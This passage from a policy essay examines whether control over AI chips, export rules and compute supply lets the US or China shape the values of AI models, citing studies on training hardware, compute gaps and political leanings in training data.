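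Remote disabling would give a supplier a much stronger veto. In one design, the chip would need a new digital licence from time to time and would drop to 1% of its normal performance if the licence ran out. The supplier could then punish a customer long after the sale. Whoever issued the licences would have great power over every country that used the chips, so Ansari expects many governments to find the idea unacceptable. Remote disabling would also take a long time to introduce. According to another estimate in the paper, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and the new chips would take four more years to become widespread.

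A supplier could not learn anything about a model's answers from a location check or a remote switch. Another proposal is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This might eventually connect control over hardware more closely to a model's values. The second processor could record a short digital fingerprint of the training data, so that an inspector could check whether the developer had used a particular collection of text. A government could, in principle, allow chips to train models only on text it had approved.

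This would give whoever issued the permission some power over a model's values. But someone would still have to read the text and decide what to approve, because a fingerprint only shows whether two files are the same. The developer could also change the model later by fine-tuning it on chips without the device. The technology for proving what happened inside a chip is also not ready for this use. Ansari reports that the security features of Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips at once, while training a leading model takes thousands.

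### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls to affect models much more directly on 12 June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The department acted through the developer and did not have to take away any chips. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

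An executive order that month called for a voluntary system in which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

A government with this kind of access can check a model's values far more easily than a chip supplier can. Its officials can ask the model about abortion, Taiwan or the president, read the answers, and tell the developer what they dislike. If they can also delay the release, they can press the developer to change those answers. The withdrawal in June stopped people from using two models for 19 days, but did not in itself dictate what the models would say. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing system, so outsiders can't easily tell whether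 officials have asked for changes in private.

This power works best on American developers, who have to obey American orders. If a foreign company trains a model on Nvidia chips and publishes the weights, American officials can read the model's answers like anyone else, but they have no similar way to make the company change them or to recall copies already downloaded.

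## Do models take on the values of the country whose chips they use?

If American chips spread American values, the models that Chinese, French or Saudi developers train on American hardware should reflect some of those values. The chips could spread values by affecting the models directly or, more plausibly, because a country that buys American chips might end up with American models as well. There are plenty of cases to check, since many developers outside the United States use American chips, but far fewer developers have used Chinese chips.

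A chip is called "American" here if an American company designed it, although TSMC usually makes it in Taiwan. TSMC has also made many of Huawei's chips. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) report in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. People who expect chips to carry values presumably mean the values of the designer's country, since nobody seems to worry that ChatGPT has Taiwanese values.

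Developers often don't disclose what hardware they train their models on. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the documentation of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for another 1,581, but this may be an overcount. They treated the use of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as strong evidence, and some documentation may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model.

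The researchers also used public reports to map which developers train on which chips. This table combines examples from their map with others described below:

| | American chips | Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| **American developer** | Claude (Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips), Gemini (Google chips) | None |
| **Developer elsewhere** | DeepSeek-V3 (China), Mistral's models (France), Falcon-40B (United Arab Emirates), ALLaM (Saudi Arabia), all on Nvidia chips | Spark 3.5, Pangu Ultra, GLM-Image, LongCat 2.0 (all China) |

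Ríos and colleagues link no American developer to Chinese training chips, and the models in the cell below are all from China. Limited supply is a major reason for this. Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips in December 2025 because it could not meet demand in China, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025).

Without an example of an American developer's model trained on Chinese chips, nobody can check whether such training would make the model's values more Chinese. Someone could do part of the test cheaply by running an American open-weight model on Huawei chips and comparing its answers with those it gives on Nvidia chips. But this would test only the effect of running the model on Chinese chips, not of training it on them.

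### Foreign models on American chips

Chinese developers trained 100 out of 103 models on American hardware, according to a widely quoted count. AI Frontiers gives this figure for "last year", which would be 2024, and credits Adamson and colleagues. They write more generally that Chinese developers rely "overwhelmingly on American chips".

The year given for the count of 103 is doubtful. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024. By comparison, 103 in one year would be surprisingly high, so that count may cover a longer period or more kinds of model.

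Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of the 130 models they studied were trained on Western hardware. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) lists 22 notable models from purely Chinese teams, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. These counts depend on what developers disclose, and they predate the recent growth in training on Chinese hardware.

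Nearly all of these Chinese models used American hardware, and DeepSeek-R1 clearly shows that this isn't enough to give a model American values. Egan cited R1's censorship as a reason not to rely on Chinese infrastructure, but DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it trained exclusively on Nvidia chips. The American chips didn't prevent the censorship, though they might have had some slight influence that this comparison can't isolate.

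Selling American chips to China has not spread American models there either. AI Frontiers argues that the sales instead help Chinese developers compete, by giving them more computing power. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rent large numbers of American chips in Southeast Asia. Many Western companies run Chinese open-weight models on American chips, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. So American hardware helps to spread Chinese models, including in the West.

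Developers in the Gulf have also used American chips to train their own models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-40B on 384 Nvidia chips rented through Amazon's cloud. The Saudi government's data and AI authority, SDAIA, used Nvidia chips for ALLaM, a family of models for Arabic speakers. SDAIA could choose the Arabic training text and decide how the models should answer questions about religion or alcohol without asking Nvidia.

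But SDAIA built some versions of ALLaM from Meta's Llama 2. If those versions share some leanings with American models, those leanings may come from Llama. SDAIA also trained a smaller version from scratch, and comparing it with a Llama-based version of the same size would help to show how much of ALLaM's outlook comes from the American model. The chips could not explain any difference, because both versions used the same kind.

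### Chinese models on Chinese chips

The first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware was reportedly Spark 3.5, which the speech technology company iFLYTEK released in January 2024. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model*, Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, announced that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei's Ascend servers. Z.ai did not disclose how many chips it had used, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*. GLM-Image makes pictures, so a test of its values would have to look at what it draws and declines to draw.

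LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, is a much larger language model. Meituan says that it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses an average of only 48 billion for each token, a word or piece of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, and Meituan used about 35 trillion tokens:

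6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

They estimate that 50,000 chips of the likely type could do this in about a month. Meituan did not name the chip but said each one had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. This rules out Huawei's newer Ascend chips and points to the older 910B or something similar. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that Meituan's account is feasible and internally consistent, although outsiders can't verify how smoothly the training went.

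It is less clear which chips Z.ai used to train GLM-5, its main language model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai used about 100,000 Huawei chips for the GLM-5 family and no Nvidia chips at any stage. The developers' own report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes adapting the finished model to run on seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's, for example by compressing its weights to fit on a single Huawei machine. This does not show which chips Z.ai trained it on, so the model is not in the table.

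DeepSeek may offer the best comparison of models that one developer trained on different chips. It trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and reports suggest that it used both Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4, which came out in April 2026. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that DeepSeek's reported stock of 16,000 Huawei chips could have handled much of V4's post-training, but they see no proof that it used them for pretraining. Tom's Hardware reports Huawei's claim that 1,000 of its chips carried out post-training on V4. If that is right, DeepSeek may have used Huawei chips to teach V4 which questions to decline, after using Nvidia chips to teach V3 the same thing.

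A researcher could put the same political questions to both models many times, in Chinese and English. If V4 answered differently, the chips might not be the cause, because DeepSeek also changed the training data and methods. But if the two models had very similar leanings, that would be good evidence that the choice of chip made little difference.

### Moving a finished model to other chips

A finished model consists of numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculations that use them. Engineers can run it on a different kind of chip by using software that translates the calculations into instructions for that chip. A weight that training set to 0.37 is still 0.37 after the move, unless the engineers round it to save memory.

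The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on three types of Nvidia chip in the cloud. They checked their setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test.

Running on American chips did not make GLM-5.2 behave like an American model. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved attacking software. CAISI tested for dangerous help rather than political opinions, but a model's values, as defined here, include what it refuses to do.

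Moving a model to different chips can still change some of its answers. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model does billions of these sums for every word, and a tiny difference can occasionally lead it to choose a different word.

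Ríos and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, partly because of the hardware. They also mention an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-4.6, whose score on a science test ranged from about 0% to 85% depending on which company ran it. A gap that large probably reflects mistakes in how some companies set up the model, as well as any differences in their chips.

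None of these figures measures values. Rounding could change the answer of a model that was almost evenly divided on a question such as euthanasia, but it should push some answers one way and some the other. It is hard to see why rounding errors on an American chip would consistently favour American opinions.

### The comparison with 5G

Some American officials believe that the United States lost an earlier contest of this kind to Huawei, which sold 5G mobile network equipment around the world. AI Frontiers quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, as saying that countries chose Huawei because the United States failed to offer attractive export packages. Advocates of exporting AI don't want the same thing to happen with AI.

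AI Frontiers replies that the comparison is misleading because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use Huawei's 5G software, whereas AI chips can run models from many developers. The article adds that American companies have no control over how customers use chips after selling them. This is a little too strong, since export licences can restrict who uses the chips and for what. But the article is still a good answer to the claim that selling the chips will also sell the models.

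Kratsios may still be right about why countries bought Huawei's equipment. Better financing and more convenient packages might well help American companies sell data centres.

Even 5G is a weak example of hardware spreading values. Huawei might be able to use its equipment to spy on a network or shut it down, which is a serious concern, but routing people's calls through a Huawei mast doesn't make them adopt the Chinese government's views.

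Dean Ball, the main staff author of President Trump's order on AI exports, warned in November 2025 that the United States might build and even subsidise data centres abroad, only for customers to use them "to run models from China or elsewhere" (quoted in AI Frontiers). He proposes that American model developers work with chip companies and data centre operators, and run AI services in other countries themselves. OpenAI for Countries, for example, aims to build data centres abroad and offer versions of ChatGPT that suit local needs.

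This could work, because a government that signed up with OpenAI would get an OpenAI model. But the contract would determine which model people used, and OpenAI could offer the same contract in a data centre with someone else's chips. AI Frontiers found that most of the deals announced by December 2025 were simple hardware sales. The American exports programme now asks companies to offer models as well, but buyers can still take the servers without the models.

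### Lock-in through Nvidia's software

The best argument that chips create lasting dependence is about CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades improving CUDA, which includes large libraries of ready-made code. A developer that has used it for years will have programs written for it and engineers who know how to fix them. To change chips, the developer would have to rewrite and test a lot of code, and mistakes could interrupt an expensive training run.

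CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, came out twelve years later. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has had to send teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK to help them convert their code. Many Chinese developers have therefore kept their scarce Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished models.

Critics reply that this dependence can be overcome. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares AI chips to generators. A generator's manufacturer does not control what people do with the electricity, and its owner can replace it. Anthropic first trained Claude on Nvidia chips but has moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. Google, which relied on Nvidia for some of its early breakthroughs, now trains Gemini on its own chips.

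These examples show that switching is possible, but not that it is easy. Google designs its own chips, and Amazon and Google have supplied Anthropic. A university with two engineers might be stuck with CUDA for much longer.

Governments can also force companies to switch chip suppliers. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), American regulators approved the sale of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but China's government did not let Chinese AI companies buy them. China was apparently willing to accept the drawbacks of leaving Nvidia, at least for a time.

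Even if the critics are wrong and nobody can ever leave CUDA, developers would not take on American values as a result. CUDA's libraries contain instructions for operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and they work the same way whether the training text praises the Communist Party or condemns it. The dependence would, however, make Nvidia very rich and an American threat to cut off chips more frightening.

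Lock-in might favour certain models more on Chinese hardware than on Nvidia's. Because so many developers already use CUDA, a ministry with Nvidia servers can choose among models from many countries. On Huawei servers, the models that run best may be those whose developers have done extra work to support Huawei's chips, and Chinese developers have the most reason to do it. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's hardware, and Z.ai wrote special software so that GLM-5 would run well on it. A ministry with Huawei servers could therefore end up with a Chinese model simply because it was the easiest to install. This would be bundling, although other developers could end it by adapting their own models to Huawei's chips.

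### The hardware lottery

Chips can also affect which kinds of AI people develop. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out many of the central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to make them work well. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did this with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

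Hooker also describes capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images. They need operations that graphics chips and Google's TPUs don't do efficiently, so researchers found them slow to train and hard to test on a large scale. An idea that runs poorly on existing chips may look worse than it is, and fewer people will work on it.

LongCat suggests that something similar can happen when a country has to use its own chips. Meituan's main problem was a lack of memory on each chip, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think it designed LongCat around the limits of Chinese hardware. For example, the model processes only part of a long text at each step, and it stores common word patterns so that it can look them up instead of recalculating them. If Chinese and American chips continue to have different strengths, Chinese and American models may become less alike in design.

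A different design would not necessarily lead to different values. LongCat's way of saving memory might make it worse at following a long argument about abortion, but would not make it more likely to take one side. Meituan could train the same design on texts and ratings that favoured either side.

The hardware lottery may have had a more general effect on values. Graphics chips helped neural networks overtake older systems in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. Someone had to write down what such a system should say about abortion, whereas a neural network learns from an enormous amount of text and can pick up opinions that nobody chose to give it. In that sense, hardware has influenced how AI systems come to have values. But it has done so in China as much as in the United States, so it can't explain why models from the two countries would answer differently.

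## Does a shortage of chips decide who gets to build models?

A chip supplier may affect whose models people can use, even if it can't choose what a model says about contraception. This selection effect is the most plausible way for control over hardware to shape values, but it works only if a shortage of chips keeps some developers out of the market.

### Where developers could rent AI chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped where developers could rent AI chips in October 2023. They covered six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Each company groups its data centres into "regions", and customers must choose which region will do their work. Using the companies' websites and customer interfaces, they listed every region and noted which of Nvidia's main AI chips it offered.

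They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of them and the United States had 22, but the American ones were better equipped. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Most of the Chinese regions offered the V100, which dated from 2017.

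The researchers then sorted the world's countries by the best chips on offer there:

| Class | Countries | Best chips on offer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 15, besides the United States and China | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training | Japan, France, India |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 (2017), better suited to running finished models | Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa |
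| Compute Desert | All the rest | None | Kenya, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

Some governments could regulate AI through data centres on their own territory. Japan, for example, could require developers to submit their training data for an audit before using data centres there. Brazil would have less control over training but could still decide which finished models ran in its data centres. Kenya could not regulate either training or the use of finished models this way.

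The classes are a poor guide to who can build a model. The United Arab Emirates was in the Compute Desert, yet the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-40B by renting chips through Amazon's cloud. Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips, but it was also in the Desert because the census covered only the six companies' Nvidia chips. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, was in the Compute South.

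The census also didn't show how many chips each region had, which cloud companies keep secret. The researchers interviewed ten experts, who generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type. The true gap was therefore probably wider than the count of regions implied.

The interviews also suggest that a lack of chips can be a result of having few AI developers as well as a cause. One expert said that very few cloud customers do pioneering AI work, so cloud companies see little point in putting their best chips everywhere. They put those chips in the United States, where most early developers of large models were. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training jobs there without losing much performance. A Kenyan university could have done the same if it had enough money, so its lack of money and engineers may have mattered more than the lack of a data centre in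 Nairobi.

### The supply of chips in 2026

Later work measures computing power instead of counting regions. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates that the United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the whole period since 2022. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, since companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. China had about 18% of the chips but about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips were weaker models.

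The largest data centres are even more concentrated. As of July 2026, companies had built or were building more than 60 very large AI data centres, only three of them in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's biggest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, then estimated how much power the buildings could use and how many chips were inside. They put its capacity at about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The 81,000 estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

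China will not catch up soon by making its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best 2026 chip is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and one seventh as powerful as its B300. Overall, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030. American export controls are a major reason, because they keep the machines that print the densest circuits out of China.

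Broadcom, another American company, supplies Google's TPUs and shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips is worth half an H100, its output for the whole year is equivalent to 750,000 H100s. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Cambricon is gaining ground alongside Huawei, but Cambricon and China's other AI chipmakers would have to grow enormously to narrow this gap substantially.

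A country that would prefer Chinese chips can't easily get them. As of September 2026, Huawei still couldn't meet demand in China and had shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, a government that wants to train a large model almost has to use American-designed chips.

### Chips that China could have bought

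The American government is only partly responsible for China's shortage. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that sellers had asked to export. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. If each approved chip matched an H100, together they would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

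Despite US approval, Chinese companies had not bought any of Nvidia's H200 chips by mid-May, because their own government would not let them, Brookings reports. Beijing had reason to expect the United States to ban the H200 once Chinese companies relied on it. The United States had done so with the weaker H20, which it banned in April 2025 and allowed again in July.

They also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Brookings compares this with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments from the early 2000s while a local company, UnionPay, improved. Chinese shops put up with worse service for years, and UnionPay eventually became as good as its foreign rivals. Chinese AI developers similarly have to put up with weaker hardware while local chipmakers improve. So the customer's government can also decide who gets enough chips to compete, and it may accept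 a shortage now to stop depending on the supplier later.

Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting American chips abroad. Smugglers also bring some chips into China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved about $3 billion worth through Malaysia. Brookings describes such evasion as marginal in scale, but at least one leading developer seems to depend on foreign data centres. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

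If Moonshot is right, the November rule on renting chips could affect Chinese AI more than the original ban on buying them. But the company expects the rule to delay its models rather than stop them, and it has some reason to overstate the damage.

Money is also a constraint. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to another Brookings commentary. Some Chinese start-ups could not have afforded as many chips as OpenAI even without restrictions on sales.

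### How far behind the restricted developers are

Despite all this, the best Chinese models are close to the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones using a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

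This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. If no better open model came out in the following year, the lag would reach about 14 months.

Other measurements give larger gaps. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 tests and put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the secret tests probably better predict how the models would do on unfamiliar work.

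Raschka also measured the gap for American open-weight models. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, and therefore about three months behind Kimi. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, while Moonshot has to rent chips abroad. Amazon may have used most of its chips for other things, but its case shows that a company can fall behind one with much less hardware.

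The forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests that a fivefold American advantage in compute might produce a lead of only three to six months because many companies share that compute and use much of it for purposes other than building leading models. The group estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. Building a leading model depends on how much compute a company can put into a single project, so China could partly compensate by concentrating its chips in fewer companies.

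### Catching up with yesterday's models

A shortage of chips is a much bigger obstacle to building the best model of the year than to matching an old one. Egan reported that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months, as developers find better training methods and better data. There are three eight-month periods in two years, so after two years the share of the original compute that a developer still needs is:

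½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

The Technology Innovation Institute used 384 Nvidia chips to train Falcon-40B. Two years later, a developer using the latest methods could match Falcon-40B with about 48 of the same chips running for just as long. After four years, the developer would need about six.

Over the same period, the leading developers come to use far more compute. According to Our World in Data, the amount used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or about 18-fold every two years. A developer that began with 384 chips would therefore need about 7,100 after two years to keep the same fraction of the compute used to train leading models.

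Almost no one can now carry out the largest training runs. Our World in Data gives the highest known estimate as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about 10²⁵ operations, which 50,000 Chinese chips could do in about a month. At that speed, the same chips would need almost eight years to train GPT-6 Astra. The seven largest training runs in the data are all by OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, although about half of the notable models have no estimate.

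These two rates also give a rough idea of how far behind a shortage should put a developer. Halving every eight months means that a given amount of compute goes about 2.8 times as far each year. Multiplied by the 4.3-fold growth in compute itself, this makes the leaders' training effectively about 12 times as powerful every year. Suppose another developer always has one tenth of the leaders' compute but uses equally good methods. Its lag is the time that the leaders take to improve tenfold:

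log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months

The lag would be about eight months with one fifth of the compute, and a little over three months with half. AI Futures Project's figures for OpenAI and DeepSeek imply a five- to tenfold gap in compute, and so a lag of roughly eight to eleven months. This is close to the estimate from the secret tests, but the calculation is too crude for the match to mean much. It assumes, for example, that everyone learns about better methods at the same time.

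If Kimi is only three months behind, Moonshot must have had more compute than expected, used it better, or found a shortcut. Distillation is one possible shortcut, but a model trained on an American model's outputs might pick up some of that model's values. In that case, a Chinese competitor would add less variety of values than one might expect from its nationality.

Under these assumptions, a developer with a constant fraction of the leaders' compute stays about the same distance behind. A developer that can't get any more chips still improves, but only 2.8-fold a year, so it falls further behind. Export controls could therefore preserve an American lead without stopping China from making models good enough for a school tutor.

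### The price of using a model

The cost of running an AI tutor may matter more to the Kenyan education ministry than the cost of training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year.

For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. At those prices, the cost of answering a million questions from pupils would have fallen from $300,000 to about $400.

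Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, dropping by about 66% every three months at first and by about 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye think this may be because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Test scores are an imperfect guide to real work, so a good tutor may not have become cheaper at the same rate.

Cheaper models give the ministry more foreign developers to choose from, which weakens any one supplier's power over what children hear. They do less to help a Kenyan university build its own model. The university would still need engineers and a large collection of Swahili text, and it would have to persuade the ministry to choose its model over a cheap foreign one. Falling prices could even discourage local developers, who would be competing with something almost free. The ministry could instead adapt a foreign open-weight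 model, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

### Scarcity and the spread of open models

A shortage of chips may also have helped Chinese models spread, by giving their developers a reason to publish their weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 three days after unveiling it in July 2026, because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Moonshot also planned to release the model's weights within days, which would let other companies offer Kimi K3 to users on their own chips.

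A shortage of chips can limit how many people a developer serves, as well as slow down training. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would soon match American ones in ability while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. A country with more chips can serve more users, even if its models are no better. A Chinese developer can get around this disadvantage by publishing its weights, because American and European companies then provide the computing power.

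Scarcity also gives developers a reason to make models efficient, as Meituan did when it designed LongCat for chips with little memory. A model that runs well on weak hardware is useful to a foreign company or ministry that lacks the best chips.

Still, it is hard to say how much of China's openness is due to the shortage. Amazon published Ergo's weights although it has plenty of chips, and Meta did the same with Llama. A developer with a slightly weaker model may publish it because customers would not pay as much for it as for the best closed one. Brookings also points to Chinese policy, which emphasises using AI throughout the economy rather than having the best model. Moonshot's shortage of computing power gave it an extra reason to publish Kimi K3, but it might well have done so anyway.

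Low prices also have several causes. Brookings cites estimates that Chinese models cost about one sixth as much to use as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the difference can be much smaller for the best models. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. American developers with plenty of chips can evidently offer cheap models too.

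Many Western companies already use Chinese open-weight models, which have competed with well-known closed models for some time. For example, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a combined test score in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automated tasks, while closed developers keep an advantage in some harder areas.

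But how much people use a model is a poor measure of its influence over values. A company might use a Chinese model to sort millions of invoices without anyone reading an opinion in the results, while an AI tutor that answers a few thousand questions about religion or contraception could have much more influence. The spread of open models does show that a shortage of chips has not kept Chinese developers out of the market, even in the country that restricts their chip supply.

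## At which stage of training do political leanings enter a model?

Researchers have two main explanations for a model's political leanings. The model may inherit them from its pretraining text, or its developer may add them in post-training, perhaps without meaning to. Which explanation is right affects how much power a chip supplier has. Pretraining a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so a supplier can prevent it by withholding them, but some kinds of post-training need very little compute.

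### The case for the training text

Most researchers used to assume that models inherited their biases from text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace this view partly to two papers from 2023. Feng and colleagues found that the political slant of a model's pretraining text predicted the model's behaviour on contested topics. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers to opinion surveys resembled those of the groups who write a disproportionate share of the internet.

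In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the politics of the text directly. They sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one.

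The team then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They reworded and repeated each statement, collecting 2,160 answers. Across eight policy issues, a model's positions closely matched those in its training documents, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

OLMo 3 was the only one of the three models with data and versions available from several stages of training. Its base model already leaned in the same directions as the later versions, though less clearly. A smaller share of the post-training documents were political, but those were more one-sided. In the first post-training dataset, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. So post-training may have strengthened leanings the model already had.

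This is good evidence that the political leanings of models and their training text are correlated, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model would have matched another model's data nearly as well as its own. The study covered only English, and a correlation across eight issues has only eight data points.

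### Adding state media to a model's training

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested cause and effect by changing a model's training text. They first collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and almost 200,000 from an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then searched for the same passages in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers can use for training.

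Over 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the training data.

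The researchers started with Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text. They gave separate copies extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary web pages. Each copy then went through standard post-training in English. The researchers asked the copies in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, and compared the answers with those of a model given no extra pretraining.

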